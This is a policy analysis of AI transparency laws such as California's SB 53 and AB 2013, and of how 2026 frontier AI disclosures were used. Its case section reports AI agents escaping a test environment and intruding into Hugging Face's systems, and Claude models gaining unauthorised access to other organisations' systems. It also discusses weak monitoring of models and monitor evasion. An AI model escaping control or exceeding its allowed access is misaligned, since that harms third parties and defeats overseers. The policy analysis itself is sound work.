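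AB 2013 requires disclosure but names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general would probably have to use California's general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. By comparison, breaches of the EU AI Act's transparency provisions can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may also invite a far more expensive lawsuit than one for saying too little.

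The third is the impact gap between accurate disclosure and any change in what companies do. Most developers train their models on as much of the internet as they can. A customer who reads a summary and objects to this may find that every good alternative was trained the same way.

The companies' first responses to AB 2013 were mostly thin. OpenAI posted a short document listing broad categories such as "publicly available data". Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI services, and acknowledged that its data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law, which shows that the law permits better answers than OpenAI and Google gave. Shen and colleagues judge that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's data or copyright, or to lead to better practices.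 They read the documents soon after the law took effect and didn't study what happened inside the companies, so their evidence is stronger on the quality of the disclosures than on their effects.

The fourth company, xAI, sued to block AB 2013. It argues in its complaint that the law forces it to speak and to give up trade secrets, and that the information would help competitors rather than consumers. This objection fits a detailed disclosure much better than the summaries the other companies posted, since rivals and customers would learn little from the phrase "publicly available data".

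### Experts and officials as the audience

The documents differ in who receives them and what the recipients can do.

| Document | Who receives it | Who can check it | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework (three states) | Public | Company insiders; in Illinois, also the auditor | State attorney general |
| Transparency report (three states) | Public | Outside evaluators, as far as they have access; in Illinois, also the auditor | State attorney general |
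| Internal-use risk summary (three states) | State officials | Officials, mainly from the summary itself | State attorney general |
| Incident report (three states) | State officials | Officials, with help from whistleblowers | State attorney general |
| Audit report (Illinois, from 2028) | Public and officials, with redactions | The auditor, who sees unredacted material | State attorney general |
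| Model documentation (EU code) | Companies that build on the model; AI Office on request | AI Office | European Commission |
| Safety report (EU code) | AI Office | AI Office, which can demand access to the model | European Commission |
| Training data summary (AB 2013) | Public | Nobody without access to the data | Probably the attorney general; people who lost money because of a missing disclosure |

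Apart from AB 2013, these laws don't depend on consumers. They don't require a notice on the chatbot's screen, a signature or a click. SB 53's findings refer to informing "the government and the public", and mention public trust and accountability rather than purchasing decisions. Defenders can therefore argue that users' disclosure fatigue is irrelevant, because a 200-page model card they ignore is still useful if a specialist reads it and an official can act on what the specialist finds.

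The small number of disclosers also helps. The drafters of the safety part of the EU code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If 15 companies each released four models a year, there would be 60 reports, or little more than one a week. A single watchdog could read them all, whereas a consumer would face well over a thousand privacy policies.

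Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique mostly doesn't apply to these laws either. It excludes reports that the government collects in order to regulate, such as the incident reports, the internal-use summaries and most of what the EU requires. The published frameworks are more like corporate filings, which the critique also excludes when the audience is experts. The critique applies directly to AB 2013, because the bill's supporters wanted it to inform purchases.

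Disclosure requirements may also change what developers do before anyone reads the disclosures. To describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, a company must adopt a method, and it then risks a penalty if it doesn't use that method. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules.

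### Old failures at a higher technical level

Sceptics can accept all of this about the audience and still expect the laws to fail. Earlier disclosures did little partly because consumers ignored them, but also for other reasons, several of which apply to expert readers too.

One problem is the lack of a common standard. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" deciding when a model becomes dangerous, but it prescribes no threshold, test or format. New York's wording is slightly firmer, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the question. If one company reports that its model gives little help with biological weapons and another reports moderate help, a reader can't tell which model is riskier, because the companies may have used different tests. Investors can compare companies' profits because accounting rules define profit. New York's office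 could issue rules that reduce the problem in that state.

Secrecy is harder to remove because some of it is justified. A full account of how a model helped testers plan an attack could help an attacker. But the developer makes the first decision about what to redact, and it can redact trade secrets, which are a broad category. In California, an outside expert who doubts a redaction has no right to see the redacted text. Experts may learn little from the yearly incident reports, because there are so few developers that officials will have to leave out a good deal to keep the companies anonymous.

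Even a complete report needs a competent reader with time to check it. Shen and colleagues think that government agencies have few if any AI experts, and use food labels to show that expertise alone wouldn't be enough. The Food and Drug Administration employs many scientists, and in 1994 it tested a random sample of foods and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. Yet it later stopped random testing, as did the Department of Agriculture, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. In California, an emergency management office receives AI incident reports, and SB 53 provides no fee to pay for specialists. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of administering their laws, which should make it easier to hire specialists.

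Some claims are also harder for experts to check than others. Evaluators can test some of a model's dangerous abilities once it is available, although the public version may have safeguards that hide them. But even experts need access to the training data to check a summary of it, because a model may never repeat a text it was trained on, and researchers have shown that it can also produce passages word for word that were not in its training data.

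Shen and colleagues want laws on training data to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who could explain the disclosures to everyone else. They agree with defenders of mandated disclosure that such intermediaries should be the readers, but doubt that they will get enough information or that the disclosures will have any effect. As with company filings and privacy policies, intermediaries need expertise, funding, comparable data, a way to check it and someone able to act on what they find.

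The shortage of alternatives is worse for catastrophic risk than for training data. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant is less likely to fall ill, but a customer who leaves a developer with weak protections against biological weapons is hardly any safer, because the danger comes from what someone else might do with the model. Even if every user read and understood the reports, each would have little personal reason to switch. Business customers and investors may care more, since a disaster could cost them money, but they would bear only part of the harm.

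So these laws depend on officials far more than restaurant grades do. In the three American states, officials can penalise a large developer that breaks its framework, misleads the public or fails to report, but not one that publishes a weak framework and follows it. Outsiders who suspect a violation can ask the attorney general to act, as one watchdog did over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, but they can't sue for the penalty or demand the developer's records.

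## What has happened to frontier AI disclosures after publication

SB 53 took effect only in January 2026, but watchdogs, evaluators and officials have already tried to use what AI developers publish. Three cases are well documented: a complaint about an OpenAI model, a long risk report from Anthropic, and an intrusion by OpenAI's AI agents into another company's systems.

| | OpenAI model | Anthropic risk report | Intrusion by OpenAI's agents |
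|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone read the disclosure? | Yes, a watchdog group | Yes, journalists, a blogger and outside evaluators | Yes, officials read OpenAI's voluntary account |
| Could they check it? | The wording, but not the key technical claim | Partly, and only with the private version | Partly, within limits that OpenAI set |
| Did the developer change course? | No known change | It was expected to revise an earlier report | Yes, in several ways |
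| Did an authority act? | The attorney general's office would not say | None known | Yes, in at least 16 states |

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles dangerous abilities. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with OpenAI's report on the model and concluded that the company had released the model without those safeguards. The group alleged that this violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new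 AI safety law*).

OpenAI said the Midas Project had misread the framework. In its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, the company had stated that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that the model lacked this ability. OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report's statement was meant to clarify it.

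Both documents are public, so anyone can judge the argument about wording. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, read them and said the requirement did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if it was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. SB 53 requires developers to publish and justify changes to a framework, but that duty does not seem to cover clarifications, so a developer might narrow a promise by clarifying what it meant.

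The dispute about autonomy is much harder for outsiders to settle. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement, and acknowledged it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A watchdog with only the published report can't repeat those tests or question the experts.

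In February the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. On 10 August Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, told a hearing that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported. Her remark suggests that the attorney general had not publicly resolved the complaint by then, though a confidential investigation may have been under way.

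The case is good evidence that mandated disclosure can make a developer's promises easier to contest, since The Midas Project needed only two documents and about a week to do so. The case is weaker evidence that anyone can enforce those promises, because the decisive facts were inside the company and the outcome is unknown.

### Anthropic's 186-page risk report

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers of the models it had developed by mid-July. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

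People read the report even though it was long enough to tire a professional. Most news coverage led with the change in the misalignment rating, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The article argues that the report's fourth section contained a more serious disclosure. Anthropic has filters that should stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, but for eleven months they had not run on conversations with contractors.

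In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through all 186 pages and found much that was new. One admission he picked out was that AI agents with access to sensitive resources had worked without monitoring or restrictions.

As with company filings, a few readers can be enough, because one who finds an important admission on a late page can tell everyone else. But journalists mostly reported the headline rating, much as investors missed changes in the text of annual reports. A report this long therefore depends on a few people willing to read all of it, and no one is required to pay them.

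None of these readers could test the rating itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, was better placed because Anthropic showed it the internal version of the report. METR gave its assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

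Anthropic and METR both rated the risk as low, but how long that rating holds depends on the reason for it. If the risk is low because the model can't do much damage, the rating may no longer hold when the company trains a more capable one. Effective safeguards could keep the risk low for longer. A reader who saw only the word "low" would not know how long to expect the rating to hold.

METR's view of the safeguards depended partly on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission doesn't show that Anthropic was trying to look better, since details of what its monitors miss could help someone evade them. But whatever the motive, the public version made the monitoring look stronger, and readers couldn't have discovered this from that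 version alone.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described the review as relatively lightweight. They could check whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether the records behind it were accurate. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic made no cuts, and METR changed some minor wording but no conclusions.

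### A speed-up of nearly two

METR had much more information for its next review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, because Anthropic supplied the private report and extensive other data. The review covered the danger that AI could speed up AI research faster than people can manage the risks. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by mid-July.

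The public and private reports gave different impressions of how close Anthropic was to doubling the speed of its research with AI. In the public version, Anthropic reported a considerable speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

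Both descriptions are accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But a speed-up of 1.3 would also have matched the public description, and would have been much less concerning. San Diego's restaurant grades lost information in the same way. A law requiring only truthful statements would not prevent this, but one requiring the estimate and its range would, unless the developer could redact them.

These reviews have at least affected what Anthropic publishes. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report in May 2026 and found that the section on automated research did not support its own conclusion. METR then issued an updated review and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report similarly. A revised report helps later readers, but it doesn't show that the company developed or guarded its models differently.

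### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic then announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR would have deeper access, similar to that of employees. It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

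The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use its equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports, though it could have vetoed the October review. It can still require the team to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

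In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the finding concerns a model the company is about to release.

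For its November review, METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the review's findings depended significantly on the missing material. This is a useful protection because it tells readers when a conclusion rests on evidence they can't see. They still have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which other experts can't check.

An outside reader can also lead a company to look harder at its own records. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling material for METR in August found records that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. This is a small example of forced measurement,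 in which a company learns about a problem by preparing to report on it. It is a single episode, reported by the company itself, and a more thorough internal search might have found the same incident.

Intermediaries need more than access. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. Companies also grant this access voluntarily. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but Anthropic still chooses who gets access. Illinois will give auditors a legal right to see unredacted documents, but only from 2028.

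### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

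Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the law counts a loss of control over a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. The intrusion compromised a company's computers without any reported injury. A spokesperson for the emergency office said the law was "not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That aim is reasonable, because an office that receives many minor reports could miss a serious one. But requiring an injury before a report is due gives officials little warning of events that might cause one.

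The public learned of the intrusion because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. Hugging Face had already detected it and told the FBI, so OpenAI may have expected the news to come out anyway. Anthropic and Meta soon reported their own incidents. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to a separate incident from May that OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate. Their report, published in late August, covered only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded, so the inquiry could explain the agents' behaviour much better than the company's. Calvin told Mission Local that the investigators had done a good job but had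 said little about OpenAI's organisational failures.

State officials responded quickly. On 3 August, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), the attorneys general of 15 states asked OpenAI to do three things:

- preserve its records of the intrusion, earlier incidents and internal safety concerns;
- make sure that no employee suffered for reporting unlawful or harmful activity;
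- stop certain internal tests of its models' hacking abilities until it could show that it was able to run them safely.

In the letter, the officials warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, and that a court could impose sanctions if the company failed to keep relevant records. They did not establish any violation. None of the 15 states has one of the three frontier AI disclosure laws, so the officials relied on more general powers. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation.

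Publication helped the 15 attorneys general, who based their letter on press reports, Hugging Face's account and OpenAI's statement. Several of their requests for records quote OpenAI's statement. A company whose words are used this way may say less next time. Mandatory reporting would reduce that temptation by making silence unlawful.

On 21 August, OpenAI called on California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The change would require developers to monitor those models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would probably have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and was the first major AI developer to ask for changes to it.

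OpenAI also began rewriting its own safety rules because of the intrusion. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training to improve safety. These are the clearest changes of course in any of the three cases. They followed a serious event that became public, so it is impossible to tell how much the companies were responding to publicity and how much to the discovery that their controls had failed.

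Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blames the governor's 2024 veto of his earlier bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut models down, and Wiener believes it would have covered the intrusion. He is not a neutral judge of his own bill, and he was running for Congress when he said this. Nobody can test the claim, because audits check whether a company follows its procedures and could still have missed the weakness that the agents found.

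### Transparency scores before the law

The three cases concern only two companies, but *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers more of the industry. It scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about areas such as training data, computing power and the use of their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the latest edition, published in December 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

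Part of the fall may come from changes in the index. The 2025 edition was the first to revise the original indicators, so a company could lose points without publishing any less. It was also the first to include companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Their addition can't explain why Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* does not separate the effect of the new indicators from that of Meta's own conduct.

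Comparing companies within the same year is more reliable, because they were all scored on the same indicators. Stanford HAI concludes that transparency depends mostly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it, rather than on incentives across the industry. This is to be expected when disclosure is largely voluntary, and it is an argument for a mandate. The scores can't show how well SB 53 works, because they came out a month before the law took effect, but they could serve as a baseline if a later edition keeps the same indicators.

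The index also measures something different from what the new state laws require. Companies were most secretive about their training data and computing power, neither of which is central to a frontier AI framework. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still score badly, or publish a lot about its data but little about catastrophic risk.

### SB 53 as a source of evidence

On 10 November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation, published a long guide to implementing SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends the law as a way to avoid both locking in bad rules, which may happen if lawmakers act before they understand the risks of AI, and acting too late, which may happen if they wait for better evidence. The law lets companies decide how to manage risk but requires them to disclose what they do. Officials can then check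 the companies' claims and use what they learn to write better laws.

This test is more modest than asking whether the law has made AI safer, and SB 53 has met only part of it so far. The Midas Project's complaint showed that it is unclear when a developer may reinterpret its framework, a weakness lawmakers could fix. But the year's most important evidence came from outside the statutory reports. OpenAI chose to disclose the intrusion, and METR learned about Anthropic's monitoring through a private agreement. Officials may have learned more from the confidential summaries that developers send them, but outsiders can't judge that.

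Singer and colleagues acknowledge these gaps. They say California needs stronger evaluators and must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also leave open how detailed frameworks should be, which companies the rules should cover and how officials should sort incident reports. The authors know the subject well, but several have links to the organisations involved. One has since joined the California emergency office and another Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

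### From disclosure to auditing

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed several California bills on independent audits by mid-September 2026, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that his office called them the first American standards for independent audits and assessments of AI.

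SB 1119, one of the new laws, goes well beyond disclosure. It requires operators of companion chatbots, which people use for conversation and friendship, to assess the risks to children, submit to independent child safety audits, and limit by default how long a child can chat. The law covers ordinary products and harms to their users, so it does not fill the gap in SB 53 over what frontier models do during testing.

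At the federal level, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December the White House set a deadline, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so auditors may have to start work before they know which standards to apply.

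That order of events illustrates a worry that Cotra raised in September. Unlike companies reporting their profits, AI developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check. Researchers also have no settled way to measure whether a capable model would try to escape human control, and good results on existing tests may only show that a model has learned to pass them. Cotra wants developers to publish the evidence itself, so that researchers can argue about it and develop standards. On this view, auditing complements disclosure but can't replace it.

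There is little evidence that a year of disclosures produced these measures. Wiener had proposed mandatory audits in SB 1047, two years before California's new laws and before SB 53 existed. Anthropic explained its arrangement with METR by the growing power of its models and the need for stronger safeguards and public accountability. Cotra links the wider interest in outside evaluators to the summer's incidents and the speed of AI progress. Disclosure contributed in that people can't respond to an incident they have never heard of. However, the disclosures that mattered most were voluntary, so they don't show that SB 53's mandate led to audits.

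### How far the cases can be trusted

The evidence from these cases is weaker than that from the best studies of credit, food and water disclosure, because it has no comparison group. The cases number only three, span less than a year, and all involve large companies that attract constant press attention. Reporters and watchdogs also choose what to write about. If a framework quietly led a company to fix a problem, or if nobody noticed a false statement, it would not make the news.

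It is also hard to say what the companies would have done without the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began as a voluntary commitment, and SB 53 made it enforceable. A fair test would compare how closely OpenAI followed the framework before and after January 2026, but outsiders would need internal records to make the comparison. Rapid improvement in the models over the same period would also complicate the result.

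Comparing states is unlikely to help because a change made for California also reaches users in Texas. The same problem made state comparisons a weak test of Proposition 65. Comparing developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue limit would be better in principle, since only those above it must publish frameworks, but there may be too few companies near the limit. Illinois's audits could be more useful because, from 2028, they would give researchers a yearly record of compliance that doesn't depend on leaks, complaints or companies' own admissions.
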